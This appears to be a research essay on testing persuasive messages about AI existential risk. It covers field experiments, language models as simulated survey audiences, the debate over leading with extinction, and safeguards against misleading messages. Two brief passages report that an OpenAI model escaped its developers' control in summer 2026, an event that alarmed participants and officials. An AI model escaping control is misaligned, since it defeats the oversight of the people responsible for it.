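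Field experiments, which measure effects on voters during real campaigns, are even more discouraging. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments with nine new ones, and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most of the evidence concerned letters, phone calls and visits rather than television or online advertising. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and found only a small effect on Democrats' share of the vote.

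If none of a campaign's messages has any effect, choosing one that is 33% better than average gains nothing. But an average effect of zero doesn't prove that every message fails, and Kalla and Broockman say that campaigns might still develop more persuasive ones. An effect of 0.015 points per showing would be almost impossible to distinguish from zero in a field experiment, but it could be worth paying for if millions of people saw the advertisement.

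Voters are also unusually hard to persuade in general elections, because most follow their party and have already heard the arguments. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels give no guidance. They also found that campaigns persuaded people long before general elections, but the effects faded by election day. Existential risk is probably closer to a ballot measure as long as the main parties have not taken clear opposing sides on it. Fading would still be a problem for a group that wants people to stay concerned.

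Some field evidence suggests that experiments can beat judgement, although it concerns the choice of audience rather than message. Working America, which sends canvassers to people's homes, used early experiments to find out which voters its visits could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, choosing voters this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing them by polling, experience and intuition. In some other elections, the experiments found no group that the canvassers could persuade.

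As far as Hewitt and colleagues know, nobody has done the equivalent test for messages, because it would require measuring many different advertisements in the field. An organisation that uses survey results therefore has to assume that effects shrink by the same proportion outside the survey, so that the best message in the survey is also the best in the field. This assumption would fail if, for example, the messages with the strongest immediate effects also faded fastest. Somewhat reassuringly, when Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed studies that had tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, the ones that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time.

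### The American anti-drug campaign

A large, carefully planned campaign can still fail. Between 1998 and 2004, Congress gave the Office of National Drug Control Policy over $1.2 billion for advertisements and other work to keep young people off drugs. The planners reviewed the research and consulted more than 200 experts, according to GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors. They tried out advertisements in 12 cities before showing them nationwide.

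*Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) reports a $42.7 million evaluation that followed young people from 1999 to 2004, with 8,117 interviewed in the first round and 5,126 in the fourth. Their recall of the advertisements rose over time, but the evaluators found no sign that the campaign reduced marijuana use. Among those who had not used drugs, greater exposure was associated with weaker disapproval of drugs and a stronger belief that other young people used marijuana. In some groups, including girls, it was also associated with a higher chance of starting.

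The Office objected that the evaluation was poorly suited to measuring the campaign's impact and that the campaign had changed since, but GAO judged the findings credible. Still, the evaluators couldn't randomly assign who saw the advertisements, so they compared similar young people who had seen different amounts, and something other than the advertisements may have caused the apparent harm. A later study by Michael Slater and colleagues, which Drug Policy Facts quotes, linked exposure to a rebranded version of the campaign with a lower chance of starting to use marijuana.

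This history is a weak argument against randomised message testing, because the 12-city trial wasn't a randomised message test. It aimed to raise awareness of anti-drug messages, and GAO had found that its evaluators didn't measure even awareness adequately. Westat and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* notes that the trial also used existing advertisements. The national campaign later added new themes, such as a link between drug money and terrorism, so the trial's success was little evidence that the later advertisements would change behaviour.

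A randomised experiment that asked teenagers how many of their classmates used marijuana might have caught one of the problems early, but it might also have missed it. Teenagers may not conclude that everyone is taking drugs until they have seen several advertisements a week for years, rather than one in a survey. An organisation that plans to repeat a warning about extinction for a decade has the same difficulty, since it can't learn from a single showing whether people will eventually become numb or fatalistic.

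### A small charity with little reach

A test pays for itself if the winner's advantage makes up for the money that the organisation could otherwise have spent on reaching more people. If the whole budget is B, the test costs C and the winner is better than a random pick by a fraction g, the test is worthwhile when

(B − C) × (1 + g) > B

At $2.50 per participant, testing five messages on 625 people each costs about $7,800 and gains 15%, so it pays only if the budget is above about $60,000. Testing them on 5,400 people each costs $67,500 and gains 33%, so it pays only above about $270,000. A charity with $20,000 to spend on leaflets would do better to pick a draft by judgement and print more copies. These thresholds stay the same if all the effects shrink by the same proportion outside the survey. They would be considerably higher if they included the cost of writing five drafts and paying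 somebody to run the test.

On the other hand, messages about existential risk may vary more in their effects than presidential advertisements do, because much of the audience is new to the argument. The lesser-known candidates of 2018 may be a better comparison. Their advertisements had an average effect of 2.27 points, with a spread of 1.26 among advertisements in the same experiment. With those figures, the $7,800 test would gain about 50% and pay for itself on a budget of about $23,000. Nobody has measured the spread for existential risk messages, so a small charity can't tell which budget threshold applies.

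Several charities could also share a test. Ten groups that each spend $10,000 on similar audiences have a combined budget of $100,000, which is enough to justify the smaller experiment even on the presidential figures. Sharing works only if the groups are willing to use the same message, and the message that does best among students may not do best among churchgoers.

Spending is a poor measure of reach when the audience is small and powerful. A briefing for 30 legislators may matter more than a leaflet for 30,000 households, but there are too few legislators for an experiment. The charity can instead interview a few former legislators or their staff, who may at least point out what the intended readers would misunderstand.

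Checking comprehension is worthwhile even for the smallest charity. If 30% of readers misunderstand the main request and a rewrite fixes the problem, the share who understand it rises from 70% to 100%, a relative increase of 43%. Support may rise by less, because some of those extra readers will disagree with the request. A problem that common is cheap to find, since testing the message on ten strangers will almost always reveal it.

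## Language models as simulated audiences

A charity that can't afford thousands of participants can use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to simulate its audience. According to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), the usual prompt contains a description of a person or group, such as American women over 40, followed by a text and survey questions. The user runs the prompt hundreds of times with different descriptions and averages the answers. To simulate an experiment, the user also runs the prompt without the text and compares the two averages.

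*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) traces the idea of simulating people with language models to two early projects. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 detailed American life stories and called the resulting respondents "silicon samples". Aher and colleagues had similar models take part in classic psychology and economics experiments.

A charity could use a simulated audience to predict which message would perform best in an experiment, to imitate a focus group, or to flag unclear wording. Nearly all the evidence is about predicting answers and experimental results.

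### The early result

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's simulations with 70 preregistered survey experiments on Americans, which had measured 476 treatment effects on 105,165 people. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

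If that figure applied to five drafts on one issue, GPT-4 would choose between them better than an experiment on 27,000 people. But it comes from pooling effects across many subjects, and some subjects are easier to change minds about than others. Suppose the average effect varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and messages on the same subject vary around their average by 1 point. A model that knew every subject's average and nothing else would have a correlation of

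1.6 ÷ √(1.6² + 1²) ≈ 0.85

and would be useless for choosing a message. GPT-4 probably knew more than that, but the headline figure can't show how much more.

A separate set of 15 megastudies, covered in the version *Nature* published in 2026, is a better guide. Megastudies test many treatments against each other, usually for the same purpose. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results there, though about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. That is respectable, but experts' forecasts are sometimes little use for ranking similar messages, as the study of pro-mask messages showed.

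GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. This doesn't change how the messages rank, but a charity that used the predictions to plan an experiment would recruit only a quarter of the people it needed. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

Models may be worse at predicting which audience a message suits than how well it works on average. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A charity that wants one leaflet for churchgoers and another for students would need to predict an interaction, because it expects the leaflets' effects to depend on the audience.

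### Tests with newer models

The most up-to-date test is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for each effect directly, without simulating any participants. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only results that first became public after their training data ended. These are the average squared errors, in squared standard deviations, for 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026:

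| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

All the models forecast more accurately than simply predicting no effect every time. Behavioural scientists' forecasts did not, in three studies of attempts to change everyday behaviour. The newer models' forecasts were also much less exaggerated than GPT-4's. When GPT-6 Astra forecast a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two effects, the real difference averaged about 0.09. The forecasts could be less exaggerated because the models are better or because Vivalt asked for effects directly.

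These forecasts may still be too rough for choosing between similar messages. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 25. The true effects of advertisements in the 2020 presidential race had a spread of only 0.34 points. Some of Astra's apparent error is sampling noise in the trials, and a model that overestimated every message on an issue by the same amount would still rank them correctly. But Vivalt didn't test how well Astra ranks messages on the same issue.

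Tests closer to a charity's problem used older or smaller models, which did badly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 climate interventions. The models predicted individuals' answers almost as accurately as standard regressions, but missed the interventions' average effects by about 9 points out of 100, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers correlated only very weakly (0.10) with the accuracy of the estimated effects. A company that shows its simulated public matches real polls therefore hasn't shown that it can identify which message will work.

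The simulated people's actions also matched their beliefs too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only 0.11 among real participants, but between 0.39 and 0.75 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini, depending on the prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite, simulated attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but simulated behaviour showed no consistent pattern. Campaigns therefore have reason to be especially wary of simulated predictions about behaviour, such as whether people will contact politicians.

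An obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on human data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) found that training on 210 past experiments made simulated answers more realistic, even in new studies. But models that give more realistic answers may still misestimate an intervention's effect. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tried to reproduce two vaccination trials. In the Swedish trial, a payment had raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for checking. Four models fine-tuned on related studies estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

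When the researchers fine-tuned the models on a pilot sample from the trial itself, the models predicted overall vaccination rates well. But their estimates of effects reproduced the pilot's chance errors and were no more reliably accurate than a forecast of no effect.

Simulated answers can also supplement a human sample instead of replacing it, an approach *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* favours. In the Swedish trial, this improved precision as much as recruiting up to 15% more people would have. A simple regression on four questions about vaccine attitudes did almost as well, so a charity that already asks participants for their views before showing them the message would probably gain little by adding a model.

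### People who are too typical

A simulated focus group needs participants who are as varied as real ones. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found too little variety in GPT-3.5's answers. Some newer models still have the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini by having each play 14,000 Europeans, using the characteristics of real survey respondents.

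The researchers compared each answer with an estimate of the average answer among people with the same characteristics. The correlation was 0.44 for real respondents, 0.59 for those simulated with Gemini and 0.55 for those simulated with GPT-5-mini, so the simulated people were more typical of their groups than the real people were. Real people's answers to 15 questions also varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, compared with about five for the simulated people.

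The Pew Research Center's survey experiment also found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Giving the model more detail about each person may not solve this. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that "digital twins", simulations modelled on particular people, don't yet reproduce those people's views.

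These studies tested survey answers rather than group discussions, but focus groups depend even more on participants whose views differ from what their profile would predict. For example, a model that exaggerates political differences might well have missed the support for a binding international agreement among conservative men in Engagious' sessions. A simulated group can still give a moderator a list of objections to listen for, but it can't show how common they are, and getting the same objections from a second simulated group is poor evidence that the list is complete.

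### Prompts, memory and old news

Small changes to a prompt can alter the results. Older models' survey answers also depend on the order and labels of the options, according to research cited in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). In Li and Ji's study, giving Claude 3 Haiku examples of similar people's answers made its own answers more realistic but raised its error on the interventions' effects on action from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Choosing between the prompts by how realistic the answers looked would therefore have led to less accurate estimates of those effects.

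Newer models seem more consistent, at least when they forecast effects directly. When Vivalt ran the same requests twice, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 97%, and changing the prompt had little effect on accuracy. A charity can check its own setup by shuffling the drafts and rewording the instructions. If these changes alter which draft comes out on top, the results don't show which draft is best.

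A model may also do well because the results were in its training data. GPT-4o estimated the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which was closer to the published figure for the whole trial than to the 4.7 points in the sample Batistoni and colleagues were using. This suggests that GPT-4o may have been trained on the published result, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its training data. Another model, OLMo 2, has public training data that includes the trial, yet it failed to reproduce the trial's results.

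Memorization can't explain all of the early success, because GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with results that weren't public when its training ended. But tests on well-known material could still overstate a model's accuracy. Schröder and colleagues slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and found that models' ratings became significantly less similar to people's, though the size of the change varied by model. A charity's new leaflet would be similarly unfamiliar to a model.

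The audience for messages about AI risk also changes quickly. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff is April 30, 2026, so unless the prompt supplies later news, its simulated Americans' responses won't reflect the news of the escaped AI model that horrified many of Engagious' participants that August.

### Playing a newcomer to AI risk

Language models would help small charities most by finding unclear wording, but this may also be the task where they least resemble the audience. Their training data includes the specialist debate about AI risk, including forum posts that use "alignment" and "compute" without explaining them. Like a staff member with the curse of knowledge, a model might rate a sentence as clear when it would confuse a newcomer.

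Telling the model to play someone who has never heard of AI risk might help, but it would then have to predict what that person doesn't know. It could miss a real misunderstanding, such as taking "mitigation" to mean "mediation". Because models tend to caricature the people they simulate, it could also portray a reader without a degree as confused by words that such readers actually understand.

None of the studies above tested whether simulated readers misread the same phrases as real ones. They measured opinions, intentions and behaviour. A charity could run a small test on its next leaflet. Staff would ask a model to list the phrases that newcomers will misunderstand and what they will take each one to mean, then interview ten strangers and count how many of the strangers' mistakes were on the list. The model doesn't have to be very good to be useful, because the technical writers who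 tried a similar task in 1996 did badly.

Until somebody does this, a model's warnings are more useful than its approval. An editor can recheck a flagged phrase in a minute, so a false alarm wastes little time. The leaflet still needs testing with human readers even if the model rates all of it as clear.

### Safe to Say

Safe to Say already sells this kind of simulation to AI governance advocates, though its regular issues are free. Each issue takes a news story and lists what to avoid, use and say with policymakers, the press and the public. The service says it tests every recommendation on "modeled audience panels" that simulate congressional staffers, reporters and voters. Organisations can also request an analysis of their own audiences.

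Its home page mentions no comparison between these panels and real people. Such a comparison matters most for simulated staffers and reporters, because the published tests cover ordinary survey respondents and trial participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on how to show that simulated people are valid. A common shortcut is to trust a model in a new setting because it did well in a related one. Trusting a panel of simulated staffers this way would require extrapolating even further, from the general public to a small group of professionals with their own incentives.

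As its main example of why wording matters, Safe to Say reports that changing "ban" to "standards" shifted support by 9 to 20 points in a study of 60,000 people. That is much more than most messages achieve, but a ban and a standard are different policies. People who support one and oppose the other may have understood both, so part of the shift comes from the change in policy.

Checking the service wouldn't require access to Congress. It could publish predictions of which message in a pair will work better with voters before somebody tests them in an experiment. About 200 pairs would be enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from guessing, though noise in the experiments would raise that number. A few interviews with former staffers would at least reveal obvious mistakes in its predictions about staffers. Meanwhile, advocates can treat its advice as they would a thoughtful colleague's.

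### Fifty drafts instead of five

Language models can also write the messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban and a carbon tax by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, compared with an unrelated text. In the two experiments that also used messages by members of the public, those messages worked about as well as the models'. Readers thought the models' messages came from someone better informed and more logical, but less unique and less inclined to tell stories.

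In those two experiments, some participants read a draft that another person had picked from five the model had written. The picked drafts raised support by 0.94 points more than the model's other messages (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88). An advantage of nearly a point would be surprising, because people are usually bad at predicting what will persuade others. The difference may be due to chance, or these early models may have written some obviously weak drafts.

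Because drafts from a model cost little, it is worth considering more of them, but testing them all in one experiment would leave too few participants for each. A model can instead write 50 drafts and rank them, so that only the top five are tested. Suppose its ranking has a correlation of 0.25 with the messages' true effects, about what the evidence suggests for ratings by people. If the experiment has 3,125 participants and the messages' effects vary as much as those of presidential advertisements, then by the gain formula the final choice would have an effect about 31% larger than a random draft's. Testing five random drafts in the same experiment would give a gain of 15%.

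The 0.25 is an assumption, and 50 drafts by one model may differ less than 50 advertisements by different campaigns. Asking the model for different arguments, rather than rewordings of one, should help. But the plan carries little risk, because if the model's ranking is worthless, the charity has in effect tested five random drafts and still gains the 15%. Staff have to check the facts in the finalists, since a draft can do well in an experiment by making a persuasive but false claim.

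## Choosing the goal, the audience and what may be said

An organisation must decide what a message is for and whom it has to reach before a test can identify the best version. If it measures the wrong outcome, a larger sample will only make it more confident in the wrong message.

### A different winner for each outcome

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of outcome matters. The experiment covered 59,440 people in 63 countries. Behavioural scientists proposed 36 ways to encourage action on climate change, and the organisers chose 11 to test. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage.

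Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. They could then search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each completed page.

| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Gain over the control group |
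|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer in time and place | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share the fact | A "doom and gloom" message | 12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | None |

The three messages that did best on belief, policy support and sharing all seemed to reduce tree planting, which took some work. A campaign that chose its message by any of those three measures would therefore have picked one that did worse than a literary passage at getting people to do that work.

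The time the interventions took may explain much of this. Those that reduced planting took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other interventions seemed to increase planting, though this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. Also, 53% of the control group finished all eight pages, which left limited room for improvement. Still, a charity's readers have limited time too, and a long leaflet may take up time they would have spent writing to a politician.

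In every group, people who supported climate policies more strongly planted more trees, but the letter raised support and seemed to lower planting. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a message that raises support will also raise planting. For the same reason, a correlation between ratings and attitudes isn't enough reason to trust the ratings.

The best message also depended on the audience. The frightening message made even sceptics more willing to share the fact, but it reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. A campaign that judged the message by social media shares would have missed this loss of support among people it still had to persuade.

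Choosing the best message for each country is harder, because a national sample can be small. Vlasceanu and colleagues offer an online tool for making this choice, and report that a message about the scientific consensus raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But only 411 Romanians took part, about 34 per group, so the Romanian result could easily be due to chance. The researchers advise users to consider the sample sizes and to test any local strategy before relying on it.

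In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) report a later tournament that tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people. Unlike in the earlier tournament, interventions that stressed social relevance did most to make people share news articles. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two experiments tested different sets of interventions and a tournament can only identify the best of those it tests. Telling people their carbon footprint, a method that large environmental agencies promote, failed to change behaviour.

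### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners who believe that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to open with that risk. To build public demand for regulation, Trippenbach and colleagues would lead with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their survey. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, from July 2026, makes a similar case with better evidence. In Social Change Lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults, extinction came last on the index of willingness to act, with a score of 14, far behind job loss and environmental harms. The trial also measured behaviour, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

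The index seems to be relative, since the top theme scored exactly 100. If so, a score of 14 doesn't show whether reading about extinction moved anyone to act.

The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is not quite fair, because signing a petition is easier than joining a march, and a town has far more power over one building than a few hundred protesters have over a global industry.

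The author hopes that narrow campaigns will lead to broader laws. In Britain, the father of Molly Russell campaigned after her death against the harmful content Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than his complaint. Rules on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight might spread in the same way from children's chatbots to the most powerful AI systems. The author calls this the least proven claim in the essay and the one most worth testing.

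The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the opposite course in its 2024 communications strategy. It wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and thinks they will do so only if policymakers understand that the technology would otherwise kill everyone, including their children. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. It replied that plenty of organisations were already diplomatic, though many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI, and that audiences notice when somebody is manipulating them. Its main reason for refusing was that a softened message could never motivate a worldwide shutdown.

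Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark from a guest was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

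Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. Soares summarizes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. A friend who had helped draft the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares thought it should have been explicit about extinction, because politicians had taken it for ordinary regulation that would protect big companies or help China. Soares argues that someone who truly expected everyone to die would look suspicious asking for annual reports. Soares admits that they each saw the bill's failure as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't show who was right.

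### Where the two sides stand in 2026

MIRI still considers a global halt the only policy without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Its *Announcing* (June 2026) presented a sample treaty for such a halt.

Other groups now put nearer harms first, at least when they address the public. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, paid for an $8 million American campaign called Protect What's Human. In one advertisement, quoted in The National (2026), the institute asks whether the next generation will have human friends, teachers and first dates. Its announcement quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. PauseAI has drafted a campaign page that starts with jobs and goes on to extinction, much like the order Engagious recommends, from present harms to future ones.

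One organisation can address several audiences, as the campaign group ControlAI does. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, ControlAI's three-person team raised catastrophic risk directly with British parliamentarians and persuaded more than a hundred of them to publicly back AI safety measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the group also wants to reach ordinary people through online video creators, because its founder, Andrea Miotti, sees a "massive awareness gap".

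In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a blunt post accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI and about 1 million for another Anthropic researcher's resignation post in February 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, who had earlier opposed regulation as a gift to China, called the risk "scary as hell".

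This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public won't pay attention to extinction, but it doesn't show that Coxon's wording was better. Lichtenberg points out that opposition to data centres had become a majority view only that spring, and that posts sometimes spread because of lucky timing or an early share by the right account. Colleagues at Anthropic also publicly backed Coxon. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that Washington was already alarmed because an OpenAI model had escaped that summer.

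MIRI's supporters can say the episode shows that plain speech finally worked, while critics can say the audience was receptive because it was already angry about electricity bills and data centres. The 100 million views also don't show how many people understood the warning or acted on it.

### What experiments could settle

Some of the disagreement is about how people react, which an experiment could measure. A charity could randomly assign people to read about jobs and children, about extinction, about present harms followed by extinction, or about something unrelated. Three months later, it could offer everyone two petitions, one for compulsory safety testing and one for an international halt.

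The second petition matters because MIRI never claimed that talking about extinction was the easiest way to win support for regulation in general. If the jobs message increased signatures for testing but not for a halt, that would support MIRI's doubt that softer messages can lead to the policy it wants. If it increased signatures for both, the case for leading with jobs would be much stronger. With about a quarter of people signing, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,200 people per group, or 4,800 in total, who still answer after three months.

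The same experiment could test whether people resent a softened message. At the end, the charity would tell everyone that its main worry is extinction, then ask how much they trust it. If Soares is right about suspicion, trust should fall most among those who had read only about jobs.

No survey could show whether a bolder SB 1047 would have become law, because there was only one bill and one governor. Audience research also can't show which laws would be enough to prevent extinction. If only a global halt would be enough, a message that doubles support for incident reporting may achieve little. But the movement could miss a valuable law by insisting on a halt if modest rules would greatly reduce the danger. People who disagree about which laws are needed can accept the same test results and still choose different messages.

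### Policymakers and technical readers

Someone who writes for officials or engineers might object that focus groups are for selling an idea to millions. Expert readers can follow a long argument, and they say what is wrong with it in meetings, emails and comment threads. Government departments also have different concerns, which a survey of the general public won't reveal.

This is a good reason to talk to such readers. For example, a commenter replying to MIRI's strategy put the chance of extinction this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80%. The commenter complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. A group of eight strangers would probably not have raised that criticism. But anyone who can write it already knows the subject, so the comment can't show whether a legislator's assistant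 would understand the same page.

Feedback also comes disproportionately from people with a reason to give it. Suppose half of a briefing's readers like it and half don't. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, about 86% of the replies will be favourable. In a comment thread the bias may run the other way, because critics have more to say. Neither source includes the people who stopped reading on the first page.

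Soares was aware of this problem when he used advance praise for the book as evidence that people were ready for blunt warnings. Most elected officials the authors approached declined to comment, as did most people who worked in AI, and a table of all the attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". The result for national security professionals is more informative because Soares reports how many were asked. He recalls that of the seven they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

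Even if those seven were a random sample, the true share who would give strong praise could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. They were also judging the whole book, so their praise is weak evidence of how a two-page briefing would be received. No comparison group read a softer version.

Private approval from politicians is even weaker evidence. Soares mentions the suspicion that officials just say what they think their supporters want to hear, and notes that none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it publicly. The public endorsements ControlAI has gathered from parliamentarians are a better measure because endorsers take some political risk. But without a comparison group, they can't show whether another message would have won over more parliamentarians.

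Most other research on elites and existential risk messages has not tested messages on elites. *UK Compass* compared the metaphors that elites and the public use for AI, while Safe to Say uses simulated congressional staffers. Social Change Lab's plan on Manifund included interviews with 20 to 30 movement leaders, funders and advocates, but these people are more likely to send such messages than to receive them.

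A randomised test is sometimes possible. For example, a charity could send one version of a letter to half of the 650 members of the House of Commons and another version to the rest, then count the offices that agree to a meeting. If one version got a meeting with 20% and the other with 30%, about 300 members per version would be enough to detect the difference reliably. But offices might compare letters, and a member who learned of the experiment might be annoyed. A meeting also shows only that the letter caught someone's interest.

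For most organisations, a more practical check is to ask a few officials outside their own network to read a briefing and explain what the organisation wants the government to do. Organisations should record everyone they approach, including those who never reply. Engineers need a slightly different check, because those with settled opinions about AI risk may skim a new argument and respond to one they have heard before. Asking them to restate the argument before criticising it would reveal this.

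### When the most persuasive message misleads

A more serious objection is that an organisation that picks messages by their effects may mislead people without anyone intending to. If exaggeration persuades, the organisation will tend to choose drafts that exaggerate.

Suppose a charity tests five drafts, one of which exaggerates, and the exaggeration makes that draft more persuasive by one standard deviation of the drafts' true effects. If the charity picked at random, it would choose the exaggerated draft 20% of the time. If it ran an experiment with 625 people per draft, and the drafts' effects varied as much as those of presidential advertisements, it would choose the exaggerated draft about 28% of the time. If it knew exactly which draft was most persuasive, it would do so 49% of the time. More accurate testing makes the problem worse because the charity is choosing on persuasiveness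 alone, which the exaggeration increases.

A milder version of this problem arose in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, an experiment on stories about AI's victims, where the story of an imagined nerve agent attack was the most compelling. Fiction is not a lie if readers know it is fiction, so a charity that used the story would have to label it clearly. It should also test the labelled version, since the label might reduce the story's effect.

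True statements can also mislead. A leaflet might describe job losses accurately but omit that its publisher mainly fears extinction. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is dishonest. Many organisations care about several harms and have to choose which to mention first, and a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can start with the cost of cigarettes. A group is harder to defend if it would avoid mentioning extinction when a reader asked why it was campaigning.

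These objections don't apply to testing whether readers understand a true claim. In a comprehension test, the charity has already decided what to say and is looking for words that convey it. It picks the draft that the most readers can explain correctly, so exaggerating doesn't help. Even MIRI, which refuses to dilute its message, asks its supporters to talk to friends and family about AI risk and find out where they get stuck. Choosing which claims to make by how well they persuade needs more safeguards.

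### Fixing the content and measuring accuracy

The simplest safeguard is to settle the content before anyone writes a slogan. Staff list the claims they want to make, how confident they are in each, and any qualifications a fair summary would need. Someone outside the campaign, ideally a well-informed sceptic, checks the list. Writers can then vary the order, examples and vocabulary, but staff don't test any draft that changes a claim. MIRI has a similar aim when it looks for writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments".

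Vlasceanu and colleagues took comparable precautions in the climate experiment. They asked experts on the relevant theories to review the interventions before testing them, and decided not to deceive participants. This ruled out some potentially effective messages about what most people in a country do or approve of, because the researchers lacked the data to make such statements truthfully everywhere. Any rule against deception will exclude some messages that might have worked.

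A fixed list of claims isn't enough, because accurate sentences can still leave a false impression. The charity should therefore measure the accuracy of readers' beliefs as well as their support. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg. A leaflet might say, truthfully, that a Nobel laureate warns of catastrophe. The charity could ask readers what probability they think Hinton gives, and calculate

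average error = mean distance between readers' answers and the 10–20% range

Suppose one draft raises support for regulation by 5 points but leaves readers thinking, on average, that Hinton's figure is 70%. Another raises support by 4 points, and most of its readers give a figure close to the real one. An honest charity would use the second. A control group is also useful here, because people who haven't read either draft may already have the figure wrong. The charity could decide in advance to reject any draft whose readers are less accurate than the control group, however persuasive it is.

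Nobody knows the probability of extinction, so the charity can't mark readers' estimates right or wrong. It can test them on what the leaflet claims, whether the events in it really happened, and whether experts disagree. The last question is awkward for an organisation that is much more certain than most experts. It can honestly state its own view, but readers who conclude that everyone in the field shares it have misunderstood something important.

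The charity can also ask readers to judge the leaflet once they know more. After the main questions, it gives them a longer account that includes its reasons for campaigning and the best objections to its case, then asks whether the leaflet gave them a fair picture. Some will say yes out of politeness, so the answers are most useful for comparing drafts. If far more readers of one draft feel misled, the charity should drop that draft, even if it drew the most signatures.
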